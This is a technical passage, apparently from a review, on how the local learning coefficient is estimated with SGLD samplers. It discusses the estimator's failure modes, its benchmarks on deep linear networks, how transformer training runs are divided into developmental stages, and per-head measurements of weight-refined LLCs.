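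When the curvature exceeds about 127, the overshoot grows with every step and the chain diverges. Wang and colleagues estimated the largest curvature they saw during training at about 5,000, but they used only three text samples and the estimate may be too high. If the true value is anywhere near that, plain SGLD with these settings can't sample the local posterior correctly in the most curved directions. Because the loss is not quadratic far from the checkpoint, the weights may move to a less curved region and stay there instead of diverging. The estimate would then be finite and repeatable, but it would partly measure the sampler's overshoot.

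The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Estimates for the whole two-layer model are in the tens, but its theoretical LLC could be as high as 1.68 million. An estimate of 30 at nβ = 30 means that the disturbed networks had an average loss 1 nat higher than the checkpoint's. Even if they did no better than guessing evenly among the 5,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 8.5 nats, the estimate could not exceed 255. A rise of 1 nat is a serious drop in performance for a language model, whereas the LLC is defined in terms of excess losses close to zero.

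The rule β = 1/log n would give a much finer scale. With n set to the training run's 5 million sequences, nβ would be about 324,000. The rule gives a value of 30 for a dataset of about 150 sequences. Estimates from models with different settings are therefore not comparable. Lau and colleagues obtained values of around 1,000 for a network with 1.86 million weights that classifies handwritten digits, but this does not mean the classifier is more complex than the language model. If they used its 60,000 training images as n, nβ was about 5,450, so the same rise in loss counted about 180 times as much.

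The sampler is also sensitive to changes in the weights that leave both the network's behaviour and its theoretical LLC unchanged, such as doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix. This divides the curvature by four for the query weights and multiplies it by four for the key weights. One query direction and one key direction, each with a curvature of 1, would together contribute 0.13 to the estimate before the change and 0.21 after it. Lau and colleagues tested a similar rescaling in a small ReLU network and found that the estimate stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude. However, they used preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size, and they set those step sizes by hand to cancel the rescaling.

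### Choosing settings and spotting failure

Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain barely leaves the checkpoint and the estimate is too low. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* notes that, in the extreme case, the chain freezes and the estimate is about zero. If the step size is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or send the loss to infinity.

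They recommend a check based on the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that accepts or rejects each move with a probability that corrects for numerical error. SGLD accepts every move, but one can still calculate what the acceptance probability would have been, for example on every twentieth step. Lau and colleagues aim for an average between 0.90 and 0.95. A lower value indicates too much numerical error and calls for a smaller step, while a higher one means that larger steps would save time. (Their guide prints these two corrections the wrong way round, which contradicts its own explanation of what a low acceptance rate means.)

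A plot of the recorded losses reveals several kinds of failure. The curve should rise from the checkpoint's loss and then level off. If it is still climbing slowly at the end, the estimate can be far too low. When Lau and colleagues ran tests on networks with known coefficients, they discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain and averaged the rest.

A negative estimate means that the sampler found weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull towards the checkpoint (a larger γ) can prevent this, but all three restrict how far the sampler explores. If γ is too large, the pull overwhelms the gradient and the estimate depends little on the shape of the loss. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the sampled region should be wide enough to capture the volume around a minimum but narrow enough to exclude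 other minima nearby.

There is no agreed way to find that width. Lau and colleagues advise keeping γ between 1 and 10 when chains have problems, but they used 100 for their own language model, and Wang and colleagues used 200. For one trained model, *A Basin-Selection Perspective* found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate at several step sizes, with no range in which the choice of γ stopped affecting the estimate. The paper concludes that researchers should compare estimates only when they come from identical settings. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size varies by a factor of 300 between experiments, from 0.00001 to 0.003, so comparing estimates across those experiments would mean little.

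When the settings are kept constant, a step size that works at one checkpoint can fail at another because the curvature changes during training. For their image classifiers, Lau and colleagues calibrated the sampler once for each set of experiments and removed negative and divergent estimates by hand. They say these cases were too rare to change the curves.

The remaining checks require more computation. If chains from the same checkpoint give widely different estimates, their average is unreliable, and four chains give only a rough estimate of the spread. The most useful check for comparing components is to repeat the measurement with other values of γ, nβ and the step size. If two components' curves swap places, their order depends on the sampler's settings. A stable order is better evidence of a real difference between the components, although this check would miss an error that affects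 every setting in the same way.

### Networks with known coefficients

The main test of accuracy uses deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients can be calculated exactly with a formula Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear steps in between. Many different sets of matrices have the same product and so compute the same function, which makes the networks singular.

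For two 100 × 100 matrices, which have 20,000 weights in total, Aoyagi's formula gives a coefficient of 3,750 if the correct product is zero, 4,687.5 if it has rank 50, and 5,000 if it has full rank. (The rank is the number of independent directions in the output.) A regular model with the same number of parameters would have a coefficient of 10,000, half the parameter count. A good estimator should therefore detect both the large gap from 10,000 and the smaller differences that depend on what the network has learned.

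The first version of the method had recovered known values only in models with two parameters. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) extended the test to deep linear networks, and the later paper by Lau and colleagues includes the same experiments. They cover 545 randomly generated networks with up to 40 hidden layers, in six size groups from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. Both papers report close agreement with theory across this range, at weights that solve the task exactly and at weights found by SGD. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but do not state an average or a worst case.

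The tests have some weaknesses. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once for each size group, which left some chains with low acceptance rates and possibly poor estimates. Other chains diverged and produced no result. The tests also compare the sampler's estimate at one of the best solutions with Aoyagi's formula, which gives the lowest coefficient among all of them. Lau and colleagues expect the difference to be small but are not certain.

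The settings were also very different from those for language models. For the networks with a million or more parameters, nβ was about 72,000 and γ was 1, so the distance penalty hardly mattered. At the smallest step sizes, a chain of 50,000 steps had time to settle in directions with a curvature above roughly 0.01. In the language model, contributions fall to half their proper value once the curvature drops to 6.7. The curvatures are not strictly comparable because the two losses have different units, but accurate results from long chains at a fine scale are still little evidence that short chains with a strong distance penalty are accurate at a coarse scale.

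A second experiment compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the gradient on the full dataset and corrects the error from taking discrete steps. In a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two methods gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. This suggests that batch noise has little effect on the estimates. The agreement doesn't show that either estimate was right, because the network's true coefficient is unknown and both methods used the same formula.

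### Newer samplers and theory

Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that no existing theorem guarantees the accuracy of SGLD in singular networks. The known guarantees apply only if the gradient doesn't grow too fast with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too fast for them to apply. Earlier mathematical work shows that simple Langevin samplers diverge under such conditions if they can move through the whole space. The good results near a minimum are therefore an empirical finding that hasn't yet been explained.

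Their benchmark improves on the earlier tests by generating weight settings with different known coefficients inside the same network. They compared five samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters. The best was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. This makes steps smaller in steep directions, which addresses the overshoot in the quadratic example. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found this version better than plain SGLD in deep linear networks, and used the known coefficients to narrow down the sampler's settings before measuring anything else.

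*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) later adopted preconditioning for transformers, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* adopted it for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues list a single step size and no preconditioning for their measurements of attention heads. Repeating those measurements with preconditioning would show how much the curves depend on the sampler.

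Exact values are not yet known for nonlinear networks. The 2026 upper bounds for three-layer networks can only reveal estimates that are too high. Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that testing the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks would require substantial new mathematics. No comparable test exists for a transformer with attention.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

Both the definition of the LLC and its estimator assume that the weights are at a local minimum of the population loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* notes that any local minimum is sufficient, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to tell whether a checkpoint is at one. Checkpoints from the middle of training probably aren't at a minimum, and even the last one may not be, because a constant learning rate keeps the weights moving.

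Extending the quadratic example shows the effect. In an otherwise flat direction where the loss has slope g, the sampler drifts downhill until the pull towards the checkpoint balances the slope. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, this happens at a distance of 0.15g. The loss there is 0.15g² lower, so the slope contributes −4.5g² to the estimate. A slope of 1 would subtract 4.5 from a total in the tens.

Directions in which the loss has negative curvature also lower the estimate. A curvature of −1 contributes −0.09. If the curvature is below −6.7, the pull is too weak to hold the weights, and they move away until the shape of the loss changes.

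This makes falling LLC curves harder to interpret. An estimate can fall because the network has become more degenerate, or because training has entered a steeper stretch or passed near a saddle point (where the loss curves down in some directions and up in others). A positive and stable estimate doesn't rule out the second explanation, since many positive contributions can outweigh the negative ones. Plotting the size of the gradient at the same checkpoints would help distinguish the two explanations.

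There is some evidence that the estimate remains useful away from minima. When deep linear networks start from very small random weights, training passes close to a series of saddle points, and the rank of the learned matrix increases from one to the next. Furman and Lau tracked a modified version of the estimate during such a run and found that it rose whenever the loss dropped, matching the known increases in rank. However, these steps are already visible in the loss curve, and because the estimate was modified, the result does not directly validate the standard formula.

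*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* avoids the problem by measuring volume with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the loss on the data. The divergence measures how far a perturbed network's predictions differ from the original's. It is zero at the checkpoint and positive wherever the predictions change, so every checkpoint is a minimum. The method doesn't need SGLD's distance penalty and works with a small number of samples. But it measures something different from the loss-based volume, because the divergence penalizes every change in the predictions, including changes that improve them.

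### How far to trust the order

Wang and colleagues claim that their LLC estimates for transformers are probably in the right order, so if one head has a higher estimated LLC than another, its true LLC should also be higher. They do not claim that the values themselves are accurate. Most conclusions about attention heads need only the order to be right.

They don't test it directly, but several results lend it some support. Lau and colleagues trained ten copies of the two-layer language model from different random starting weights and found that the final estimates were very similar, so chance in training and sampling does not dominate the result. They also trained their digit classifier with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to minimise the local free energy, and compared it with ordinary SGD over 80 runs each. Entropy-SGD should find solutions with a lower LLC, and the estimates were lower.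 This comparison tests a prediction about order in a nonlinear network, although it compares whole networks and not their parts.

Attention heads are also easier to compare than arbitrary components, because all sixteen are the same size and Wang and colleagues measured them with identical settings. Any distortion that affects all heads equally leaves their ranking by estimated coefficient unchanged.

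Identical settings do not guarantee the right order, however, if the heads differ in curvature. Suppose that head A has 10 directions with a curvature of 20, that head B has 50 directions with a curvature of 1, and that all their other directions are flat. The theoretical values are 5 for A and 25 for B. With perfect sampling at nβ = 30, the estimates are:

| Localisation strength γ | Head A | Head B |
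|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.75 | 3.26 |
| 100 | 4.29 | 5.77 |

At γ = 200, the setting Wang and colleagues used, A appears more complex than B even though its theoretical LLC is only a fifth of B's. This reversal remains after accounting for the finite step size. At γ = 100, the order is correct.

Nobody knows whether real heads differ in this way. A large gap that persists across many values of γ would be hard to explain as a sampling artefact, but a small gap at a single setting is weak evidence. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark could be a more direct test because it has different known coefficients within one network. Running it with the coarse scale and strong pull used for language models would show how often those settings rank the coefficients correctly, at least in linear networks.

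## Dividing a training run into stages

A single LLC estimate means little by itself because its value depends on the sampler's settings. Estimates from the same training run are easier to interpret together, since the settings stay fixed while the weights change. In small transformers, the estimated LLC rises quickly in some stretches of training, falls in others, and levels off in between. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, an earlier version of their paper on the two-layer language model, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues use these plateaus to divide training into stages, then look for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

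### Finding the plateaus

The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate the LLC of the whole model at many checkpoints, with the same settings each time.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that draws a smooth line through noisy points without assuming a formula for it.
3. Calculate the slope of this curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
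4. Place a stage boundary wherever the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero and is smaller than a fixed tolerance.

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 draws at each checkpoint, with nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100. This took about 200 hours on an A100 processor, more than thirty times as long as the training. Wang and colleagues used different settings for single heads (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), so the two sets of estimates are not on the same scale.

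Each checkpoint also gets the same sequence of random noise and the same batches of text. This makes chance deviations similar at neighbouring checkpoints, so the curve is smoother. A test with fresh noise at every checkpoint gave a curve with the same overall shape. Because the smoothness comes partly from reusing the noise and batches, it does not show that the individual estimates are precise.

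The logarithm in step 3 compensates for everything changing more slowly late in training. It doesn't affect boundaries at peaks and troughs, where the slope is zero on both linear and logarithmic time scales. But where the curve rises, pauses and rises again, the slope may never reach zero, so whether the pause counts as a boundary depends on the time scale and the tolerance. In the language model, LM3 begins at a peak and ends at a trough, while the boundaries after LM1 and LM4 are pauses between two rises. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and the amount of smoothing. Once researchers have fixed these choices, the procedure needs no further judgement, with one exception in this run. LM5 could be divided further, but Hoogland and colleagues leave it whole because the late estimates are noisy.

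The idea of dividing training at plateaus comes from the singular learning process, and in Chen and colleagues' toy model the plateaus of ordinary training matched known solutions. For larger networks, Hoogland and colleagues expect more gradual changes with brief pauses between them. Nobody has a list of solutions for the language model, so a plateau in its LLC could also occur when complexity rises in one part of the network and falls in another. The division is useful only if other measurements change at about the same points.

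### The language model's five stages

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in estimated LLC | LLC change per doubling of steps | Change found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | – | Learns bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | +7.9 | Uses word order, learns common n-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | −4.1 | Previous-token heads form |
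| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | +8.6 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | +1.1 | None |

LM1 and LM2 take up 13 per cent of the training steps but account for about four fifths of the drop in loss and 85 per cent of the net rise in the LLC. The column for doublings shows the effect of measuring training steps on a logarithmic scale. The LLC rises about four times as fast per step in LM2 as in LM4, but it rises slightly faster in LM4 per doubling of the step count.

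The evidence for LM1 is a bigram score. Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token t′ follows each token t in the training text, which gives a frequency $\tilde q(t'\mid t)$. At a given position, the score is the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's predictions:

$$B = -\sum_{t'} \tilde q(t'\mid t)\,\log p_w(t'\mid \text{context})$$

They averaged the score over 5,000 fixed positions. Suppose "Press" follows "Associated" 80 per cent of the time and "with" follows it the other 20 per cent. A model that predicts exactly these frequencies scores 0.50 nats, the lowest possible value. A model that correctly predicts "with" from earlier words, and gives "Press" a probability of only 0.01, scores about 3.7 nats, although its prediction is better. The score is therefore lowest when a model predicts from bigram frequencies alone.

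The language model's score reached its minimum near the end of LM1, 0.3 nats above the best possible value. This is fairly specific evidence for the boundary, because the score starts rising there, while most measures of performance keep improving. The predictions that improved most during LM1 were often second halves of words that the small vocabulary splits in two, such as "ab/out" and "mot/ion".

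In LM2, the model starts to use word order. To test this, Hoogland and colleagues set the positional embedding to zero and measured the loss at 13 positions between the 1st and the 1,000th token. This made almost no difference at any position until the end of LM1, after which the ablated model did increasingly worse than the intact one. The embedding also became more orderly. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94 per cent of its variance, so the 1,024 positions lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one. This should make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens, which it must do to learn n-grams.

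Measuring how well the model predicts common n-grams requires a list of them. The list came from GPT-2's full vocabulary, because that vocabulary was built by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of tokens. The truncated vocabulary splits many of the full tokens into several pieces, and for each length n, the first 1,000 of these sequences served as the common n-grams. The n-gram score is the model's average loss on the n-th token of ordinary text divided by its average loss on the last token of the common n-grams. During LM2, this score rose sharply for n = 3 and n = 4. The clearest improvements included predictions within words such as "P/y/th/on" and "S/up/reme".

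Dividing by the loss on n-grams is meant to separate n-gram learning from a general improvement in using context, but does so imperfectly. For example, if the loss on ordinary text falls from 6 to 5 nats and the loss on n-grams falls from 4 to 3, the score rises from 1.5 to 1.67, even though both losses fell by the same amount. The examples of individual words make n-gram learning the more likely explanation.

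Hoogland and colleagues looked for these changes after they had found the boundaries. A search like this will usually find something, since many things change in any long stretch of training. They found nothing for LM5, although it covers two thirds of the run and the loss fell nearly as much in it as in LM4. They expect only large, "macroscopic" changes to appear as separate stages, so an unbroken stage does not mean that the network stopped developing.

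The procedure found LM1 to LM4 in all five runs, which used different starting weights and batch orders. Late training varied more, and LM5 split further in three of the runs. The order of events also fits earlier work at Anthropic on fully trained models, in which models with no attention layers learned bigrams and models with one attention layer learned skip-trigrams (three-token skip n-grams). The two-layer model passes through similar steps within a single run before it forms induction heads.

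### The same behaviour with a different curve

A one-layer version of the language model, with 3,091,336 parameters, complicates this account. Early in training, it develops like the two-layer model. At about step 900, both models reach a minimum in their bigram score, start to benefit from the positional embedding, and begin to improve their n-gram scores.

Its LLC estimate, however, falls between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 is the second boundary in this run rather than the first. The two-layer model's estimate rises over the same steps, even though both models are finishing learning bigrams at that point.

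Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the reason closely. The sampler's settings may have contributed, because the one-layer measurements used a stronger pull towards the checkpoint (γ = 300) and a step size three times as large. They do note that the fall in the LLC comes just before a visible bump in the loss curve, as it does in LM3.

The plateaus therefore seem to indicate when something changes more reliably than the curve's direction indicates what changes. Both models have a boundary at step 900, and both change behaviour there. But nobody could have worked out from the curves alone that both models had been learning bigrams.

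### A regression model that becomes simpler

The clearest falls come from a second transformer, which learns linear regression from examples in its context. Each sequence contains eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The four weights, called the task, are new in every sequence, so the model can predict y well only if it infers them from the earlier pairs. The network has two layers with four heads each, MLP layers, and 51,717 parameters. Training ran for 500,000 steps.

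| Stage | Training steps | Change in estimated LLC | Learning rate | Change found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | Rising | Predicts without using the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | Rising | Learns to infer the task from the context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | Rising | Copes less well with very large inputs; layer-normalisation weights shrink to zero |
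| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | Rising, then falling | Both changes continue |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | +3.56 | Falling | None |

LR1 resembles LM1. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the best prediction from the current x alone is zero, and the model's predictions are close to zero by about the end of LR1. In LR2, the model learns to use the earlier pairs. Over LR3 and LR4, its LLC falls by a third of the total amount it had risen, while its loss on ordinary sequences keeps falling.

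The evidence for these falls is stronger than for the one in the language model. The sampler ran for 5,000 steps per chain and discarded the first 1,000, and the pull towards the checkpoint was much weaker (γ = 13.3 with nβ = 66.7). When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimates with different random noise, the average standard deviation was about 4.2. The fall of 44.1 in LR4 is far larger. The fall of 12.3 in LR3 is about twice the standard deviation expected for the difference between two independent estimates, and the rise in LR5 is too small to distinguish from noise.

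Their explanation starts with layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the residual vector before a layer reads it. In the final step of this network, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{64} u_i\,(g_i\hat z_i + b_i) + c$$

where $\hat z_i$ is the i-th number in the rescaled residual vector, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the layer-normalisation weight and bias for it, $u_i$ is an unembedding weight, and c is a constant. If $g_i$ is zero, the prediction no longer depends directly on $\hat z_i$, and $u_i$ and $b_i$ matter only through their product. If $b_i$ is also zero, $u_i$ can take any value without changing the prediction. During LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of the $g_i$ went to zero, so the model read its answer from a handful of the 64 dimensions. In LR4, the collapse spread to earlier normalisation layers, above all the one before the first attention layer.

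This model was trained without weight decay or dropout, so nothing in the training objective rewarded small weights. The collapse therefore seems to reflect a bias toward simpler solutions that comes from the optimiser or the architecture.

This collapse only partly explains the falling LLC. The argument requires the weights to be exactly zero, but in practice they are only small, and nobody knows how small they must be for the argument to hold. Hoogland and colleagues also do not know how much of the fall the collapse accounts for. In theory, each newly free direction lowers the LLC by a half, so a total fall of 56.4 would require 113 such directions if the estimates were exact. That is a small share of 51,717 parameters, but the count doesn't show which parameters became free. Other kinds of collapse also occurred. Several heads settled into fixed attention patterns that ignore the content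 of the input, and the token embedding nearly lost one of its five dimensions. The change in the embedding began late in LR2, when the LLC was still rising but more slowly.

The learning rate may also have contributed to the falls in the LLC. It rose for the first half of this run and then fell, so all of LR3 and nearly two thirds of LR4 happened while it was rising. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates gave lower estimated LLCs in an image classifier. The learning rate can't explain the whole curve, since it was also rising in LR2, when the LLC rose steeply. Five runs with different seeds all went through LR1 to LR5, but this does not rule out an effect of the schedule, which would recur in every run that used it. Training the same model at a constant learning rate would show whether the falls depend on the schedule.

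For the regression run, Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, two standard summaries of how sharply the loss curves. These showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while the LLC was falling.

### What can make the LLC rise

A rise in the estimate means that the loss constrains the weights more tightly. The network may have stored more facts, as the language model did when it memorised bigrams and n-grams in LM1 and LM2, or it may have built a new mechanism, such as the induction heads of LM4. The two memorising stages together added 48.9 to the estimate and LM4 added 8.62, which fits the idea that a long list of facts is more complex than a short rule. This support is weak because the model presumably learned other things during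 LM4 and the sampler's coarse scale may not measure the two kinds of structure equally.

A rise can also come with the loss of a general ability. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained regression transformers on a limited set of tasks, so that a model could memorise the tasks instead of inferring new ones. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models first behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that works for any task. Later they specialised in the training tasks and became worse at new ones.

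Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off in the free energy formula. The general solution is simpler but less accurate on the training tasks, so the trade-off favours it early in training and favours the memorised solution later, when accuracy carries more weight. Their LLC estimates support this account. Here complexity rises as the model becomes less general, whereas in LR3 and LR4 it falls as the model gets worse at handling unusually large inputs. A rise or fall in the LLC therefore does not show whether a model is becoming more or less general.

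### What can make it fall

A fall has at least four possible causes, and each would leave different traces.

| Cause | What happens | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The same function needs fewer or less precise weights | Predictions hardly change |
| Reorganisation | Components divide the work differently | Heads take on different roles |
| Forgetting | The network loses something it had learned | The loss rises on some kind of data |
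| Measurement error | The checkpoint is on a slope or near a saddle point | The gradient grows at the same checkpoints |

More than one cause can apply at once. The regression model's layer-normalisation weights show signs of compression, and its worse performance on large inputs suggests forgetting.

The rise followed by a fall has a parallel in neuroscience in critical periods, when an animal's brain is unusually sensitive to experience and a deficit can be permanent. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found that image classifiers that saw only blurred images early in training never fully recovered, while the same blurring later did little harm. The networks' Fisher information, a measure related to curvature, rose early in training and then fell.

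By analogy, a rising LLC might mark a time when the data shape a component, and a falling LLC a time when the component consolidates what it has learned. If so, corrupting the data during a rise should do more lasting damage than corrupting them during a fall. This prediction is testable, but the stage boundaries alone cannot confirm it because they come from runs with uncorrupted data.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* studies models simple enough for researchers to inspect everything the heads do, which makes them useful for examining falls in the LLC. A typical model has one attention layer with two heads. It receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and must repeat them in ascending order. When the LLC peaks, the two heads copy overlapping sets of numbers. From about step 1,000, the LLC falls and the heads divide the numbers between them into separate ranges.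 A natural interpretation is that specialisation makes the model simpler, since each head handles fewer numbers.

Variations on the experiment show that this can't be the full explanation:

| Model | Do the heads divide the numbers between them? | Does the LLC fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | Yes | Yes |
| Two heads, without weight decay | Yes, less cleanly | Yes |
| One head | Not possible | Yes, but less |
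| Two heads, noisy training data | No, one head becomes roughly the opposite of the other | No |

Specialisation and a falling LLC often occur together in these models, but either can occur without the other. A model with one head can't divide the work between heads, yet its LLC also falls. It sorts perfectly from about step 100, and its LLC falls around step 1,000 with no change in accuracy. The pattern of numbers that the head copies becomes more regular during the fall, which looks like compression. With noisy data, the two heads still become different from each other, but the LLC stays high. Across the variants, the size of the fall doesn't match the degree of specialisation, and later in training the attention patterns sharpen further while the LLC hardly changes.

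### The fall in LM3

The language model's estimate falls only once, during LM3, and this fall is much harder to interpret. The estimate drops by 1.57, about 3 per cent of what it had gained by the end of LM2, and then rises by more than that during LM4. With nβ = 21.7, the drop means that the sampler's random changes raised the loss by 0.07 nats less at the end of LM3 than at the start.

LM3 appeared as a separate stage in all five runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall in the estimate, but a systematic error would also recur in every run. At these settings, a slope g in an otherwise flat direction lowers the estimate by about 4.7g², so a slope of 0.58 could produce the whole fall. The bump in the loss curve shortly afterwards suggests that training was passing through an uneven part of the loss landscape. Comparing the size of the gradient at steps 6,500 and 8,500 would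 be a simple check of this explanation.

If the fall is real, its cause is still unknown. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may be related to interactions between heads. Wang and colleagues propose that heads lose some of the information they had stored about simple multigrams as they begin to operate together across layers, which would be a mixture of forgetting and reorganisation.

The free energy formula allows a switch only towards a lower loss and a higher LLC, so it does little to explain LM3, LR3 and LR4, in which both fell. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem and suspect that the stages arise from one of the differences between Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

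This also limits what the stages can show about cause. In the title of the earlier version, degeneracy "drives" development. The published title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, drops the verb, and the paper leaves establishing a causal connection to future work. In both models, the LLC changes during the same stretches of training as the network's structure or behaviour. This could happen if changes in degeneracy caused the new structure, if the new structure caused the changes in degeneracy, or if both followed from what the network was learning at the time. Separating these possibilities requires intervening in the training process.

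A single curve for the whole network doesn't fully describe even LM3. Previous-token heads are forming during this stage while other heads may be losing stored multigrams, so the net change of −1.57 could be the sum of much larger changes in opposite directions.

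## Measuring one attention head at a time

To find out which heads are responsible for a change like the small fall in LM3, Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient separately for each of the sixteen heads at checkpoints throughout training. They call the result the weight-refined LLC.

### Freezing the rest of the network

The definition splits the weights into two groups. Let v stand for the weights of one head and u for all the other weights, so that a checkpoint is w\* = (u\*, v\*). The other weights stay fixed at u\*, and only v may vary. If $\mathrm{vol}_V(t)$ is the volume of the settings v near v\* with $\ell(u^*,v)-\ell(u^*,v^*)<t$, the weight-refined LLC is

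$$\lambda(w^*;V) = -\lim_{t\to 0^+}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}_V(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}_V(t)}$$

This is the earlier definition applied to a smaller space, so it counts the bits needed to specify the head's weights while the rest of the network stays fixed. V can be any set of weights, such as a whole layer or a pair of heads. One head of the two-layer model has 32,768 weights, so its coefficient can be at most half that number, 16,384. The 2,048 directions that never affect the head's output lower this limit to 15,360.

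The sampler needs only a small change. It calculates the SGLD update as before but applies it to v alone:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla_v L_m(u^*,v_t) + \gamma\,(v_t-v^*)\Big] + \eta_t, \qquad u_{t+1}=u^*$$

This update is projected, meaning it keeps only the part of each step that lies in V. The estimate is again nβ times the average rise in loss.

At the end of training, the estimates for the sixteen heads lie between roughly 20 and 50, far below the theoretical limit. With nβ = 30, this means that disturbing a single head raises the loss by 0.7 to 1.7 nats. In the same paper's ablation experiments, removing a head raises the loss by no more than about half a nat. The sampler therefore makes the head write harmful values into the residual stream, and the estimate partly reflects how much those values disrupt the rest of the network.

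### Why the parts do not add up

The sixteen values are not shares of the network's total complexity. Three loss functions, each with two weights u and v, show why. Each function has its minimum at u = v = 0, and each weight counts as one component.

| Loss | LLC of the whole | LLC of u alone | LLC of v alone | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
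| (uv)² | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the loss is a sum of two terms that share no weights. Its learning coefficient is then the sum of the two terms' learning coefficients, a result of Watanabe's that Wang and colleagues use in a footnote.

In the second case, only the sum of the weights matters, so u can rise while v falls by the same amount. Freezing v forces u to take one exact value. Similarly, two heads in the same layer that write the same information can divide the work in any proportion, but each looks fully determined when the other is frozen, so measuring them separately counts the shared work twice.

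The third case is the reverse. At the origin, v is frozen at zero, so u can take any value without changing the loss, and the same holds for v when u is frozen. Neither weight has any complexity on its own, although the pair does. Something similar could happen with two heads in different layers that are useful only together, before either has developed its function.

The third loss also shows that a component's coefficient can change while its own weights stay the same. Suppose v stays at 0 while training moves u from 0 to 1. The loss as a function of v changes from a constant to v², so v's learning coefficient rises from 0 to 1/2. A rising curve for a first-layer head may therefore mean that the head has learned something, or that a later head has started to use its output.

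The actual estimates for the heads don't sum to the whole-model estimate either. If each of the sixteen heads ends at 20 or more, their sum is over 300, but whole-model estimates at the same settings stay below 200. (These settings give higher whole-model values than those used for the table of stages.) One possible reason is that the heads share work. Another is that the loss has a practical ceiling. At nβ = 30, a whole-model estimate of 300 would mean that the loss had risen by 10 nats, making the network much worse than guessing uniformly among the 5,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 8.5 nats.

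One could use the discrepancy by measuring two heads jointly and subtracting their separate coefficients from the joint one. In the examples, the difference is zero for independent components, negative for redundant ones and positive for components that depend on each other. With real heads, one would first have to rule out the ceiling as the cause of a negative difference.

### The cost of sixteen curves

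Measuring 16 heads at 100 checkpoints, with 800 sampling steps per measurement, takes 1.28 million steps, about 26 times as many as the training run's 50,000. Freezing most of the weights saves little computation, because each step still runs the whole network to compute the loss and then propagates the gradient back to the head. At the speed of the original training, the sampling would take about 150 hours on one A100 processor. Repeating the measurements on a different kind of text would double the time.

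Wang and colleagues estimate that the compute required grows as C·H·T·log N, where C is the number of sampling steps per reading (in the hundreds), H the number of heads, T the compute for one training pass, and N the number of training steps. The logarithm presumably reflects checkpoints being spaced further apart as training goes on. By this estimate, a longer training run adds few readings, but each extra head needs its own reading at every checkpoint. At 800 sampling steps per reading, a model with 1,000 heads would need 800,000 steps for each checkpoint.

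This estimate and a test on a larger model are among the few additions in the peer-reviewed version of the paper. Wang and colleagues' October 2024 preprint already has the same head types, clusters and extra training runs, so the findings about the sixteen heads did not change in review.

### Assigning each head a type

To interpret the curves, one has to know what the heads do, and the evidence for that must not come from the LLC. Wang and colleagues classify the heads as they are at the end of training:

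1. Ablate one head by replacing its output with its average over a dataset.
2. Run the ablated model on 100,000 samples of training text and find the 1,000 tokens whose loss rises most.
3. For each of these tokens, note which earlier token the head attended to most.
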